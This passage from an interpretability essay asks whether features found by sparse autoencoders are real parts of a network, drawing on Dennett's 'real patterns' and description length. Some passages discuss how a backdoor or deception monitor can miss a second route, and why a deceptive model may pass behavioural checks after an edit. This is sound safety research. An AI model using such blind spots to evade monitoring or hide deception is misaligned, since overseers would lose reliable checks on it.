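(3, 1) = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1),

(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1).

The top line divides the activation into its coordinates, and the bottom line divides it into diagonals. We can also describe every intervention either way. For instance, adding (1, 0) is the same as adding half of each diagonal. So measuring the activations more precisely will not show which division is right.

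What the model does next may show it. Suppose the output is

y = max(0, h₁) + max(0, h₂).

If h₁ is 3, raising it by 1 raises y by 1 whatever h₂ is. Adding the diagonal (1, 1) raises y by 2 if the activation is (3, 1), but only by 1 if it is (3, −3). Each coordinate's effect is therefore independent of the other coordinate, while each diagonal's effect depends on how much of the other diagonal is present, which is a good reason to call the coordinates the parts.

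Now suppose the output is y = h₁ + h₂. Adding (1, 1) always raises y by 2 and adding (1, −1) never changes it, so the diagonals also have independent effects. This output gives no reason to prefer either division. There might still be a reason to prefer the coordinates if two separate components in earlier layers had written them. Without such a reason, agreement between methods on the coordinates would come from the text or from the methods' shared assumptions.

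Some networks therefore have a right division, while others may not. Passing both tests does not show which kind of network we have, because in the last example someone could steer successfully along a coordinate or the first diagonal.

### Useful decompositions

Some interpretability researchers conclude that no single set of features is the true one, and that decompositions are only more or less useful. The simplest argument is that we can divide ordinary concepts however we like. A model could have one feature for dogs, one for each breed, or one for dogs and several for size, shape and coat. Nobody has a principled list of simple concepts to check these divisions against.

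A more serious argument is that a system can follow a rule without containing any part that stands for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett tells of a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know when playing against the program, but no line of its code expressed that policy, which came from many other rules acting together. Finding a thousand things that a network represents as directions would not show that it represents everything this way.

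This is a strong objection to the hope of making a model safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. If a model deceived people in the way the chess program brought out its queen, the list would contain no feature for deception.

On this view, we should say only that a latent that passes both tests belongs to a useful decomposition. That leaves open why some decompositions are so much more useful than others. In modular addition, for example, a few frequencies account for far more than a few random directions would. When a decomposition keeps predicting the results of new experiments, the best explanation is usually that something in the network corresponds to it.

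### Real patterns

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a position between the realists and the pragmatists. He argues that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them piece by piece, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

He illustrates this with the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. Small shapes called gliders move diagonally across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rules, and a computer can run the game without keeping track of them. Yet they are real patterns, and someone who tracks them can predict what will happen with much less work.

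Dennett allows that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. Suppose a picture is made of 1,000 black and white dots, so that listing them takes 1,000 bits. A simple rule that takes 20 bits to state gets 90% of the dots right, and correcting its mistakes takes about 469 more bits, for a total of 489. A more complicated rule takes 250 bits and gets 96% right, and its corrections take about 242 bits, for a total of 492. Both rules cut the description to about half its length. Which one someone prefers will depend on whether they care more about simplicity or accuracy, and there may be no further fact about which pattern is really in the picture.

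In other cases, description length clearly favours one division. If Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes had 100 colours and 100 shapes, a dictionary with separate entries for colour and shape would have 200 directions, while one with an entry for every combination would have 10,000. If all combinations were equally common, naming one would take about 13 bits with either dictionary, so the dictionary with 200 directions would give a far shorter description overall. An SAE's sparsity penalty does not depend on the length of the dictionary, so it can favour the longer one.

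But if the texts contain only 50 of the combinations, 50 combined directions are enough, and the combined dictionary is shorter. The shortest description of the activations therefore depends on which texts the model processed.

 

A compressed description of a model should therefore cover both its activations and what the model does with them, including how it responds to interventions. For example, an experimenter could patch in a colour and a shape that never occur together in the texts. If the model handled the new combination correctly, only the separate dictionary would have predicted it.

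A short description is not always an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. Still, Dennett's position seems to fit the evidence best. It allows the frequencies that networks use for modular addition to be real parts of those networks, and a rare latent in a language model to have no settled boundaries.

### Which claims the evidence supports

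The table covers the three earlier claims about a latent: that one can read or move its direction with some success, that the model relies on it in ordinary operation, and that it is a single part with stable boundaries.

| Evidence | Direction claim | Use claim | Unit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs with other seeds contain the latent | Good evidence that the direction is not an accident of training | None | Weak, because every run has the same sparsity penalty |
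| A method that doesn't assume sparsity finds the same direction | Strong | Some, if the method shows that a later component reads it | Moderate |
| Steering works better than random directions and has few side effects | Strong | Weak, because the model may not normally use that route | Weak |
| Ablation or patching at ordinary strengths changes the matching answers and no others | Strong | Strong, if the controls rule out dormant pathways | Moderate |
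| The latent passes a test that it would fail if its boundaries were elsewhere | Strong | Depends on the test | Strong |

The imaginary bridge latent has the evidence in the top three rows. We could be confident of the direction claim and fairly optimistic about the use claim. The unit claim would still be open, because no experiment has yet separated the bridge from the things that usually accompany it.

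### What monitoring, editing and explaining require

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but that a guarantee about its behaviour requires a precise one.

Monitoring usually requires only the direction claim, as with the backdoor detector, but a monitor may miss more cases when conditions change. Suppose a model can produce a behaviour by two routes and the monitor detects only one of them. If 99% of test cases take that route, the monitor catches 99% of cases in testing, but it will catch only about half if new prompts send half the cases along the other route. Evidence for the use claim makes a monitor more trustworthy, but it doesn't rule out a second route.

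The evidence needed for editing depends on whether one is adding or removing something. To make a model produce text about bridges, one needs a direction that works and a measurement of its side effects. To remove the model's knowledge of the Golden Gate Bridge, one needs the use claim and something close to the unit claim, because removing a latent that covers too little leaves some of that knowledge in place, and removing one that covers too much also removes some knowledge of San Francisco.

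An editor can often detect these mistakes by asking the edited model questions about bridges and San Francisco. This is much harder when the edit is meant to remove a tendency to deceive, because a model that still had the tendency might give the same answers as one that had lost it. The unit claim therefore matters most for edits like this, where behaviour is the least reliable way to check it.

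An explanation of a model's answer requires at least the use claim, because a direction that had no effect on the answer can't explain it. Whether the explanation also requires the unit claim depends on the question. The merged latent could help explain why a model brings up San Francisco whenever someone mentions a suspension bridge, but not how the model tells the Golden Gate Bridge from other suspension bridges, because that depends on the distinction the latent leaves out.
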